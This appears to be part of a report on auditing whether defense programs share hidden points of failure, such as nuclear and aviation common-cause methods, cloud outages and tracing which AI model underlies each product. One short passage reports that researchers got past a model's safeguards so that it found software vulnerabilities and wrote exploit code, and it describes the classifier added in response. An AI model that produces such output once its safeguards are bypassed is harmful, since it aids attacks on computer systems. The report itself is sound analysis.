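| Human | The people who design, build and test it | Different contractors |
| Signal | The measurements it receives | Different |
| Software | The programs and algorithms | Both depend on model M |

A and B differ on most of the attributes, but an outage at M would stop both, so counting the differences would be a misleading way to judge whether they can fail together. Using different signals might help if a sensor breaks, but not if M is unavailable.

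NUREG/CR-7007, from 2010, revised the list of attributes and described ways to combine them. Systems differ most in technology when they work on different principles, as analog and digital equipment do. Designers can also use different approaches to digital technology, or different architectures within one approach. For a defense program, the equivalent of an analog backup might be a trained person who can do the essential work without any AI model. Two language models from different developers would be less diverse. A later section examines how often such models make the same mistakes.

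In 2023, the commissioners expanded the policy to allow risk assessments to justify alternatives to a diverse automatic system. This gives plants more flexibility but makes the risk assessment more important. An applicant still has to address the common software failure, and a low risk estimate would mean little if the analysts had assumed independence without checking it.

Under the civil aviation guideline ARP4761, aircraft engineers use common mode analysis to check whether failures that a fault tree joins with an AND gate are independent. This analysis begins with the places where the safety argument depends on failures being independent, whereas the nuclear screen usually begins with similar equipment. Other analyses cover equipment in the same part of the aircraft and outside events such as bird strikes.

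The aviation approach suits an audit of defense programs better. The AND gate at the top of the hypothetical tree joins A, B and C, so the auditor would have to compare them no matter how different they looked. She can still use the nuclear checklist to decide what to compare about them.

### How far analysts agree

A European exercise that began in 1984 gives some evidence of how much common-cause analysis depends on the analyst. Ten teams from eight countries studied the same emergency water system at the Grohnde nuclear plant in Germany. The organizers fixed the boundaries of the system, the definition of failure and the analysis of independent faults. Each team then chose its own methods for analyzing common-cause failures.

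NRC reports that most of the variation the analysts introduced came from the qualitative phase. Once they had fixed the qualitative analysis and interpreted the data consistently, the choice among established probability models made little difference. IAEA reports that the choice of model was also unimportant in a Scandinavian exercise if analysts used consistent data. An auditor worried about disagreement should therefore spend her time deciding what belongs in each group rather than choosing between β factors and α factors.

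The European teams were specialists studying one well-documented system, so auditors of public programs might well disagree more. Nobody appears to have run a similar exercise on public programs. There is also little experience with thorough screening on a large scale. The IAEA found hardly any full-scope reactor studies that had applied it in depth to many groups of components, mainly because it takes so much time.

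Plant studies have also varied in whether they considered common causes. In the studies that NRC reviewed, Seabrook's analysts used detailed common-cause models for many components, while Oconee's analysts, a year later, left common-cause failures out of their calculation. The studies' purposes may explain some of the difference. But a reader who saw only the final probabilities could not tell whether a plant had few common causes or its analysts had not looked for them.

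A written form makes such omissions easier to see. If two people fill it in separately and compare their answers before discussing them, the differences would show where the result depends on judgment. They should record a reason whenever they drop a shared item.

### A screening form for defense programs

The following form adapts the nuclear and aviation methods, and no regulator has issued or tested it. The auditor completes one form for each group of programs that should not fail together. She answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each question about what the programs share, and records the evidence. An item marked "unknown" stays on the list. A different agency, supplier or product name is not enough reason to drop an item.

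| Part of the form | What to ask or record |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which programs are these? What counts as failure, and within what period? |
| Design | Do they share software, an AI model, or a model's training source? |
| Hardware | Do they use the same type of server, sensor or network equipment? |
| Function | Could the same emergency overload or mislead them? |
| Installation | Did the same contractor set them up, or do they use the same default settings? |
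| Maintenance | Do they share a maintenance company, update service or schedule? |
| Procedure | Could one instruction or order stop them all? |
| Environment and location | Do they share a site, a cloud region, or exposure to the same hazard or hostile input? |
| Hidden parts | Do products that look different contain the same part or call the same service? |
| Workarounds | Has anyone connected the programs, or their suppliers, since installation? |
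| Causes | What could go wrong with each shared item, and which programs would it stop? |
| Protective measures | What would prevent the cause or keep it from spreading? Which programs have this measure, and what is the evidence? |
| Decision | Keep or drop each item, with a reason. |
| Screeners | Who completed the form separately, and where did their answers differ? |

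## Finding shared cloud services

An agency's contract usually names one cloud provider, but a program on that cloud may also depend on a log-in service, a domain-name company and software from suppliers that rent servers from other providers. Two programs with different cloud providers can fail together if they share any of these dependencies, so an auditor has to compare them as well as the cloud providers.

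### The layers that programs can share

| Layer | What it does | How two programs might share it unknowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Runs the data centers and the software that manages them | Two contractors rent from the same company |
| Region | Houses the computers in one area | Two providers' data centers use the same power supply |
| Control plane | Handles log-in, configuration and routing, as opposed to the computing itself | One management platform controls accounts at several providers |
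| Identity service | Checks who a user or a piece of software is | Staff of a program on one cloud log in through another |
| Domain names | Translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address | Both programs use the same domain-name company |
| Content delivery | Keeps copies of web pages near users and passes on their requests | Two public websites sit behind the same network |
| Software supplier | Sells a finished product that runs on rented computers | The supplier rents from a cloud that another program uses |

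Log-in is one of the control plane's jobs, but it has its own row because a customer can buy it from a different company.

Providers often build in the same places. The computer science thesis *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) describes a storm in Dublin that disabled a power source and its backup generator, making both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the area unavailable for many hours. Two regions of one provider can also fail together. In March 2026, damage to data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain disrupted the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud regions in both countries. An outage tracker cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) attributes the damage to drone strikes and still listed both incidents as open in November. An agency that used one region as the backup for the other could have lost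 both.

The identity layer failed on its own in September 2020. Microsoft meant to send an update to an internal test system, but a defect sent it straight to the live log-in service. According to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*, customers could not sign in to Microsoft's products or to other companies' applications that used the service, though people who had already signed in were less likely to have trouble. Some administrators could not read Microsoft's updates about the outage because the status page required the same log-in. Log-ins can also fail while the identity service itself is running. The service needs databases, access rules and domain names, and a failure in any of these can block log-ins, according to The Hacker News' *When Cloud Outages Ripple Across the Internet* (2026).

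Software suppliers can link two clouds that look like alternatives. In June 2025, Google sent a policy with blank fields to the system that checks requests to its cloud, and the system crashed in multiple regions. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that several services at Cloudflare, a large content-delivery company, also went down because they relied on an outside vendor. A customer who used both Google and Cloudflare to spread the risk could have lost services from both.

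A government version of a cloud may share layers with the public one. When a faulty router command cut connections across Microsoft's network in January 2023, the outage also affected Azure Government services that depended on the public cloud, according to ZDNet's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage*.

Customers can create a shared layer themselves by managing several clouds from one place. The US Air Force's Cloud One platform uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. ExecutiveGov's *AFLCMC's Cloud One Boosts DAF Cloud Migration Efforts* (2024) lists a security architecture, monitoring and content delivery among the services the platform adds. In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, and one unnamed source said they had reached the control plane (*U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, published by Global News).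 The Air Force would not comment, and Reuters could not establish how far the intrusion went. If the source is right, using four providers gave no protection, because the intruders were in the layer above all of them.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The best-documented disruption involving a hidden control-plane dependency began late on October 19, 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia region (US-EAST-1). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database that customers use directly and many of AWS's own services depend on.

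Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its domain name. Software automatically updates the addresses listed under that name, and AWS runs three copies of it in separate groups of data centers so that updates can continue if one fails. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It replaced a new set of addresses with an old one while a second copy was deleting old sets. This left the record empty, and none of the copies could repair it. The fault could occur only because two of the copies, which AWS ran for redundancy, were working at once.

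| Pacific time, October 19–20 | What happened in Northern Virginia |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's address disappears, and new connections to it fail |
| 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM | Many customers cannot log in to AWS's management website |
| 2:25 AM | AWS restores the address, but the system that manages its physical servers collapses under the backlog |
| 5:28 AM | That system recovers, and a second backlog delays network settings for new virtual machines |
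| 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM | Some load balancers, which share traffic among machines, drop connections |
| 1:50 PM | Customers can start new virtual machines normally |
| 2:20 PM | The event ends |

Virtual machines started before the failure kept working normally, but customers had trouble starting new ones for most of the night and morning. The failure might have had little effect on a program that used a steady number of machines, but a program that needed more in an emergency could have been unable to get them.

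For about an hour and a half, customers in every region also could not use AWS's standard user accounts to query Redshift, an AWS service for analyzing large amounts of data. Redshift was calling an identity service in Northern Virginia to look up users' groups, which AWS describes as a defect. Customers whose accounts were stored in Redshift itself were unaffected. An agency in Europe could have checked that its data and computers were in Europe and still have missed this dependency.

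AWS's support website failed differently. It moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account information began giving invalid answers, and the website blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the website to bypass that system if it didn't respond, but not if it gave invalid answers.

The outage stopped the messaging app Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). None of these services is a defense program, and the problem that reached every region lasted much less than the 24 hours that count as a failure in the hypothetical fault tree. The outage is good evidence that a provider can overlook a dependency in its own products, but weaker evidence about how long such a dependency could disable a public program.

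### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A later failure at Microsoft was closer to what a diversity audit is meant to find. Microsoft 365, which includes email and the Teams meeting service, has two gateway systems that direct its traffic. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive who described them as "independent and heterogeneous". By that description, they were both redundant and diverse in this report's terms.

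About 15 hours before the outage, Teams switched from one gateway to the other, which also served email. This routine switch increased that gateway's load and changed its traffic pattern. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. At the busiest time of the US day, these conditions triggered a software defect that had been present since July. Microsoft's systems sent requests from failed servers to the remaining ones, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A separate problem kept the safeguards from containing the failure.

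The disruption lasted almost 24 hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers had to take each server out of use, restart it, repair it, restart it again and return it to service.

The outage disrupted several kinds of public protection at once, affecting police, the health service and email security teams, which would appear in separate parts of any organization chart. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, and a pharmacy association warned of possible prescription delays because the outage had affected National Health Service email. Microsoft's tools for removing malicious messages after delivery also slowed because they could not get new threat information in time, according to ITHome's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), an account of Microsoft's final report.

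None of these services stopped completely, and people could still telephone the police. The case shows how a backup can connect two systems that are otherwise separate. An ordinary map of Teams would have shown its usual gateway. The link to the email gateway mattered only after the switch, so an auditor should ask what each program depends on when running on its backup. Microsoft plans to divide the gateway's capacity into separate pools for different services by early 2027.

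### Independence-as-a-Service

Providers and large customers can look for shared parts automatically. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, introduced a system for doing this before a failure occurs. Its short name is INDaaS, and Zhai's thesis develops it further. It works in five steps:

1. **Choose the systems to compare.** The customer names the systems that are supposed to back each other up.
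2. **Collect the dependencies.** Software modules gather information about network connections, hardware and software packages, and convert it into a common format.
3. **Build a graph.** The simplest version lists each system's parts. A second version adds the probability that each part will fail. The most detailed version is a *fault graph*, which works like a fault tree and can show that a system has its own internal backups.
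4. **Find the risk groups.** *Risk group* is another name for a cut set. INDaaS can search for the minimal groups exactly, or it can save time by trying random combinations of failures.
5. **Rank the groups.** The report puts the most important ones first, judged by their size or, if the data are available, their probability.

Zhai gives the example of a service that keeps copies of its data on three servers in separate racks. Its operator expects to lose the service only if all three servers fail. But if the racks all connect through one network switch, losing that switch would also take down the service, so the switch is a risk group of one. INDaaS looks for risk groups that are smaller than the operator intended.

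In tests on a simulated structure with 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, the prototype identified about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours. That is fast enough to be practical, but the missing 10% could matter. An auditor can check separately for the most serious omissions by finding every risk group of one, which takes a single pass through the graph. For each of the 30,528 machines, she assumes that it alone has failed and sees whether the service stops.

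Comparing providers is harder when they will not show anyone their lists of parts, but INDaaS has a private method for this. Suppose clouds X and Y want to know how much their lists overlap. Each encrypts the names on its list with a secret key, shuffles them and passes them to the other, which encrypts them again with its own key. The encryption is *commutative*, which means the order of the two keys makes no difference, so a part on both lists ends up with the same code. The providers can then count the matching codes without being able to read each other's entries.

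The method reports the overlap as a *Jaccard similarity*, the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

If X and Y each list 40 parts and have four in common, J is 4/76, or about 0.05. For very long lists, the providers can estimate J from small samples. Zhai also considered a more general form of private computation that could in principle have handled more detailed graphs, but it was too slow for large lists.

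A customer could use these scores to choose the pair of providers with the least overlap. But the scores don't show which parts are shared, so a low score can be misleading. If one of the four shared parts is a power line that both clouds need, its failure could stop both, but if all four have good backups, they may hardly matter. Only a score of zero would be reassuring, and only if the lists were complete and used exactly the same names, since encryption hides near-matches.

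Zhai calls the prototype a proof of concept that would need changes before real use. He says its limitations include complex dependencies and dependencies outside a provider's control. He also asks whether providers would have any reason to join and whether they would report honestly. The results can also go out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that a check before a service starts can't find problems that later updates introduce. The paper presents CloudCanary, which repeats the analysis at important moments such as updates. Later work saves time by analyzing only the part of the graph that an update changed.

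Even if it had worked perfectly, INDaaS might have missed the Redshift problem if its modules had recorded only installed packages and network equipment, because the dependency was a request that one service made to another while running. Someone would have had to examine the code or watch the traffic to find it.

### What outsiders can measure

An auditor can see some dependencies from the public internet, without anyone's cooperation. In *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020) examined the 100,000 most popular websites on a January 2020 list for dependencies on domain name services, content delivery, and the certificate authorities that confirm whether a site's security certificate is still valid.

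For domain names, they found the servers that hold each website's address, then checked whether an outside company ran them. Comparing names is not enough, because a site and its servers can have different names but the same owner. YouTube's servers, for example, have names ending in google.com, but Google owns YouTube. So they also checked which names appeared together on the site's security certificate, and whether the site and the servers had the same administrative records. If these checks were inconclusive, they treated a server as an outside provider's if it served at least 50 websites. They checked the method by hand on 100 random websites, and it was right every time. Comparing names alone was right in 97% of cases, and comparing administrative records alone in 56%. They left out the 18% of websites they could not fully classify.

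They also checked whether websites with two domain-name services had two suppliers. For example, servers at alicdn.com and alibabadns.com both belong to Alibaba, so a website that uses both has only one supplier.

The study found that 89% of the websites critically depended on at least one outside provider, meaning they had no alternative for that service. For each of the three services, the three largest providers could affect between 50% and 70% of the websites. Indirect dependencies made some companies much more important than their number of direct customers would indicate. Only 1% of websites depended directly on the domain-name company DNSMadeEasy, but DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, also relied on it, which raised the share to 25%.

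Such indirect links have caused failures. In 2016, an attack on the domain-name company Dyn made Pinterest unreachable because Pinterest used the content-delivery company Fastly, which used Dyn. Also in 2016, the certificate authority GlobalSign mistakenly reported valid certificates as revoked, which blocked secure access to sites including Dropbox and the Guardian. The problem lasted more than a week because computers had stored the false reports. Still, websites' critical dependence on outside providers rose slightly between 2016 and 2020.

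Kashaf and colleagues measured from one place on the US East Coast, and websites may use different suppliers for visitors elsewhere. Kumar et al. (2023), who compare countries, note that earlier studies used only one or a few locations. *A First Look at Third-Party Service Dependencies of Web Services in Africa* (Kashaf, Dou and colleagues, 2023) used four locations in Africa to study websites that matter there. These samples are of websites the public visits, so the 89% figure is not an estimate for government detection programs.

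An auditor could run the same checks on every public address that the programs use. The checks take little effort and could reveal a shared domain-name company in an afternoon. They would miss a shared database or internal service that visitors' computers never contact, so finding no overlap would rule out very little.

### Whether one large provider is safer

After the October 2025 outage, advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon and other large providers had made the economy fragile. CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder* also reports that technology experts see very few alternatives to these companies.

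Agencies may still have good reason to use shared cloud services. A large provider can afford specialist staff, spare capacity and several sites. AWS divides its regions into *availability zones*, groups of data centers with separate infrastructure, so that one physical failure should not affect most of a service. It also staggers software updates. If three agencies each bought from a small company or ran their own servers, their systems might fail more often and be easier to break into.

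The argument is mostly about how often each program fails. A diversity audit is concerned with how often the programs fail together, and the two can move in opposite directions. The table uses invented numbers and ignores each program's own faults:

| Hypothetical arrangement | Each program is down | All three are down |
|---|---|---|
| Three small providers, fully independent | 1% of the time (88 hours a year) | 0.0001% (half a minute a year) |
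| One large provider for all three | 0.1% (9 hours a year) | 0.1% (9 hours a year) |
| Three small providers, with a tenth of their failures from one shared cause | 1% (88 hours a year) | 0.1% (9 hours a year) |

Moving from the first arrangement to the second cuts each program's downtime by 90% but makes all three programs a thousand times as likely to fail together. An agency that looks only at its own program would therefore be right to move, even though a government worried about losing all three would have reason to object.

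The third row is the best reply to that objection. Small providers may rent from the same large cloud, use the same software or share a domain-name company. If just a tenth of their failures have a common cause, they no longer reduce joint failures and are still worse for each program separately. The dispute therefore depends on how independent the small providers are, and the layers help an auditor find that out.

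Good evidence on the failure rates is scarce. The tracker cited by Financial Express recorded 18 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and November 10, 2026, but has no comparable figure for small providers. Availability zones also help only customers who use them properly. In October 2026, a power failure in one of Google's three London zones stopped card payments at the bank Revolut for several hours and disrupted the video system for remote court hearings, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. These services evidently could not switch smoothly to the other two zones. A payments executive quoted by ITPro asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

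The security argument for a shared platform has a similar weakness. One well-defended platform may well suffer fewer break-ins than dozens of separate systems, but a single breach can disrupt many applications at once. Cloud One's leaders claimed in 2023 that they had stopped every attempt to penetrate the platform. After the reported breach, staff could not install updates on applications across the platform when they needed to fix newly disclosed flaws.

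As a middle option between one giant company and many small ones, a government could put each of three critical programs on a different large provider. This would keep most of the reliability, as long as the programs did not share a dependency at another layer.

### Finding cloud X behind Program B

In the hypothetical example, Program B's agency appears to have followed that advice. Programs A and C run on cloud X, and B runs on cloud Y. The auditor asks B's agency about each layer and then checks the answers:

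| Layer of hypothetical Program B | The agency's first answer | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Y | Y |
| Region | One of Y's regions | As stated; power supply not yet checked |
| Control plane | Y | Y for configuration and routing, X for log-in |
| Identity service | "Our own log-in page" | X |
| Domain names | Unknown | A company that A and C don't use |
| Content delivery | None | None |
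| Software supplier | The reseller | The reseller; its own suppliers are still unknown |

The agency's answer about log-in was honest. Staff see a page with the agency's name and logo, and its address ends in the agency's domain. An invoice from X may go to a central technology office that pays for log-ins across the agency, so nobody working on B has seen it.

The auditor finds the link by recording which outside computers B contacts. Staff stay logged in for eight hours, so a recording made in the middle of a shift might show no contact with X. She therefore asks an administrator to log out and log in again while she records. The log-in page's domain name turns out to be an alias for an address at X. She then checks B's settings, which list X's identity service as the authority whose log-ins B accepts. The settings are better evidence than the recording because they show that B needs X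 to approve log-ins, whereas B could contact X just to load an image or a font.

She adds an arrow from X to B, which makes X a risk group of one, as in the earlier fault tree.

The private comparison between X and Y would not have found this link, because it compares the parts that each cloud uses, and Y doesn't depend on X. The link exists only because of how B's agency set up its log-ins. The three agencies could instead use the method to compare their own lists, as long as each list names both the parent company and the particular service.

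If B's agency sets up emergency accounts, the auditor should record the traffic again while an administrator logs in with one, to check whether that login also goes through X.

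## Finding the same AI model behind different products

The auditor now knows how Program B's staff log in, but not which AI model the reseller's product uses. Recording B's network traffic would show only the reseller's address, because the reseller's servers pass requests on to model M. She has to work out how a model could have entered each program, then look for records or behavior that would identify the model.

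### Six routes into a program

| Route | What the program's managers can see | What would disclose the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer and usually the model | Account settings that give the exact version |
| Cloud marketplace | A bill from the cloud provider | The cloud account's usage log |
| Reseller | The reseller's product and price | The reseller's list of its own suppliers |
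| Feature inside a security or analysis product | The product's name, perhaps with an "AI summary" button | The maker's list of components and outside services |
| Router, which sends each request to one of several models | The product's name, sometimes with a menu of models | A log of which model answered each request |
| Open-weight model adapted from or trained on another | The name of the model they downloaded | Records of its parent model and training data |

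A single product can combine several routes. The Cybersecurity Operations Center at the Department of Veterans Affairs used a product from Andesite AI to help review possible incidents. The product reached Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, according to the department's inventory, cited in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department's chatbot also used Claude, on software from the data company Palantir. An organization chart would not show this link between the security team and the chatbot.

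The link is visible only because Veterans Affairs recorded the whole chain. About 100 Treasury engineers were using Anthropic products to write code, but the Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude. Spending records are even less informative. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's public spending website, a State Department award of $18,960.

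The developer may not know where its model is being used either. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the January 2026 US raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic has described the inquiry as routine. If the official's account is right, an auditor can't rely on a developer to list every program that uses its model.

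### The order to stop using Claude

The February 2026 order against Anthropic forced agencies to search their systems for the company's models. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets it exclude a supplier from defense work. It applied the label under two separate laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; the Pentagon gets six months |
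| March 6 | A Pentagon memo sets a deadline of 180 days, which also covers contractors' defense work |
| March 26 | A federal judge in California pauses Trump's order and one of the two designations |
| April 2 | A second memo restarts the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29 |
| August 27 | The California judge permanently blocks the designation she had paused |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
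| October 5 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). The appeals court applied a different law and found the Pentagon's fears reasonable. Its ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and defense contracts (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

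Under the March memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer could exempt only critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A unit that wanted an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

### How agencies and contractors searched for it

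The Pentagon relied heavily on contractors to report their own use of Anthropic's products. The March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify compliance. In April, the drone maker General Atomics passed the order on to its suppliers in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), which told them to review their work and warned that the company might ask them to confirm compliance. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and report it through an online form within about three weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

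This kind of search can find only what somebody in the chain already knows. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies often build on one another's products, so a user may not realize that an application relies on Anthropic. In Alper (2026), *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, government contracts lawyer Franklin Turner similarly said that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

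Turner's example would often be a false alarm in a diversity audit. A program that contains a small piece of code from a model's developer may never call the model, and would keep working if the developer disappeared. The order covered the supplier's products, but an auditor wants to know what would stop or mislead a program. She would leave out the harmless code and include a model trained on Claude's answers, which a search for Anthropic's products could easily miss.

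### How hard the model was to remove

Agencies that could choose among several models had little trouble replacing Claude. The Secret Service had used it to generate code in an application that offered many models. Chris Kraft, the agency's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic's Claude* that the models were "easy to change out". The State Department's chatbot could also run on other models.

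The Pentagon had more difficulty. Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran the week before the October announcement, more than seven months after the order. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, said the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play". The delay may exaggerate the technical difficulty, because the military was also fighting a war and had an incentive to keep a tool it liked.

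These cases are weak evidence about what would happen if defense programs suddenly lost a model, because the agencies that found Claude hardest to replace had months to replace it. Veterans Affairs did not tell FedScoop how its cybersecurity center would manage without Claude, and nobody appears to have reported that the center stopped working.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A second withdrawal gave users almost no warning. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for cyber defense. Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from both versions at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

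The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, nearly 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, so where a program gets its model can affect how soon the program recovers.

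According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same. This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

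The order affected every customer of the two models, but Anthropic's other models remained available. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so few programs could have depended on it. Mythos 5 is more relevant to an audit because its users were defending computer systems. On June 23, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost the model. The timing fits either the export order or the Pentagon's ban, and losing a new tool doesn't necessarily stop the work it helped with. Some US organizations regained access after the government approved it on June 26.

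The suspension still shows that an export control aimed at foreigners can cut off American users too. The developer couldn't separate the two groups, so both lost access. A manager who assumes an American agency is safe from such a rule, or an auditor who asks only whether the rule would apply to a program, could miss this risk.

### Updates that change several programs at once

A model can cause a common failure while it is still online. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

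Suppose model M's developer made the same change. Program B analyzes suspicious network activity, so its requests may look like an attacker's, and more of them would go to the weaker model. If the reseller's software discards the notice, B's staff would see the same product name and keep getting results, and might not realize that a different model was producing some of them.

Replacing a model can have similar effects. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reports that the State Department's chatbot moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and that, according to an internal document, its data would then go only up to May 2024. If Program A made that switch, its new model might have no information about a pathogen first described in 2025. Staff also lose the benefit of knowing the old model's weaknesses, because every model fails in its own ways, as Scientific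 American observed in its coverage of the Pentagon's transition.

A model can change a lot while keeping the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version got 84% right and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Those models are long out of date and prime numbers matter little to a defense program, but a customer who asked only for "GPT-4" could have moved from one version to the other without choosing to.

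Agencies can reduce this risk by asking for a fixed, dated version of the model. This protection is incomplete because developers eventually retire old versions. They may also run their classifiers separately from the model, so tightening one classifier could affect programs on several versions at once. Program C's staff could wait a week to update their security software in the earlier example because it ran on their own machines, but customers of a model that runs on its developer's computers can delay a change only if the developer lets them.

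The courts in the Anthropic cases also considered control over updates. The California judge found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already deployed in national security systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the appeals court was satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The two findings are compatible, because a developer may be unable to access a running copy of a model and still decide what the next version will do.

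### Contracts and version records

Contracts are a good place to start because agencies already have them. If an agency bought the model directly from its developer, the auditor can find the developer's name in the contract and the model version in the account settings. If the agency bought it through a marketplace, the contract may name only the cloud provider, but the usage log should identify the model that handled each request.

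She should ask for a log covering several months instead of just the current setting. A router may use M for only a tenth of requests, or only when its first choice is busy. M might then handle very little on an ordinary day but most of the work in an emergency, when it would matter whether another program also used M.

This method becomes much less useful beyond the first supplier. The agency has no contract with the reseller's suppliers and may have no right to see the reseller's contracts with them. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft advised contractors to list both Claude and "tools built on top of Claude". To do this for a purchased product, a contractor needs the product's maker to know whether it uses Claude and to answer honestly.

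### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components. If every supplier provided one, an auditor could search them all for the same model. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models, but a supplier can leave most of those fields empty and still produce a valid file.

CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in version 1.5, released in 2023. A supplier can list a model as a component and attach a *model card*, which describes its design, training data, performance and limitations. The supplier can also record the models it was derived from and any outside services the product calls. But the format requires only a type and a name for each component, so a reseller could enter "machine-learning model" and "Threat Assistant" without mentioning M.

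SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added profiles for AI and datasets. The AI profile requires a supplier, a version, a release date and a download location. A "trainedOn" link can connect a model to its training data, and another link can connect it to the model it descends from. A description of how the developer trained the model is optional.

Government guidance doesn't fill these gaps. CISA's August 2025 draft, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*, includes fields for each component's producer, name, version, license and dependencies. These would identify M if the supplier treated it as a component, but the draft has no field for a parent model or training data. In January 2026, the White House budget office's memorandum M-26-05 withdrew a government-wide requirement for suppliers to attest to secure development. It left agencies to decide whether to require software bills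 of materials in their contracts.

An SBOM traditionally lists what is inside a product, but a rented model stays on its developer's computers, and the product contains only a few lines of code that call it. A scanner that lists installed files could therefore miss M completely. The auditor should ask for a list of outside services as well as components, and for the developer's own name for the model. She should treat an empty field as "unknown", as she does with a missing arrow on a dependency map.

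### Public records of model lineage

*Model lineage* is the record of which earlier models a model was built, adapted or trained from. Most public lineage records for open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish such models. A developer can name a "base model" on a new model's page and say whether the new model is, for example, a further-trained or compressed copy. An auditor can follow these entries from page to page and discover that two models with different names have the same ancestor.

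Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for 1.86 million models on the site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They found that family trees varied widely in size and shape. They also found that documentation tends to get shorter over successive generations, and that developers rely more on templates and automatically generated text. An auditor may therefore find the least information about the model that an agency uses, which may be several generations down.

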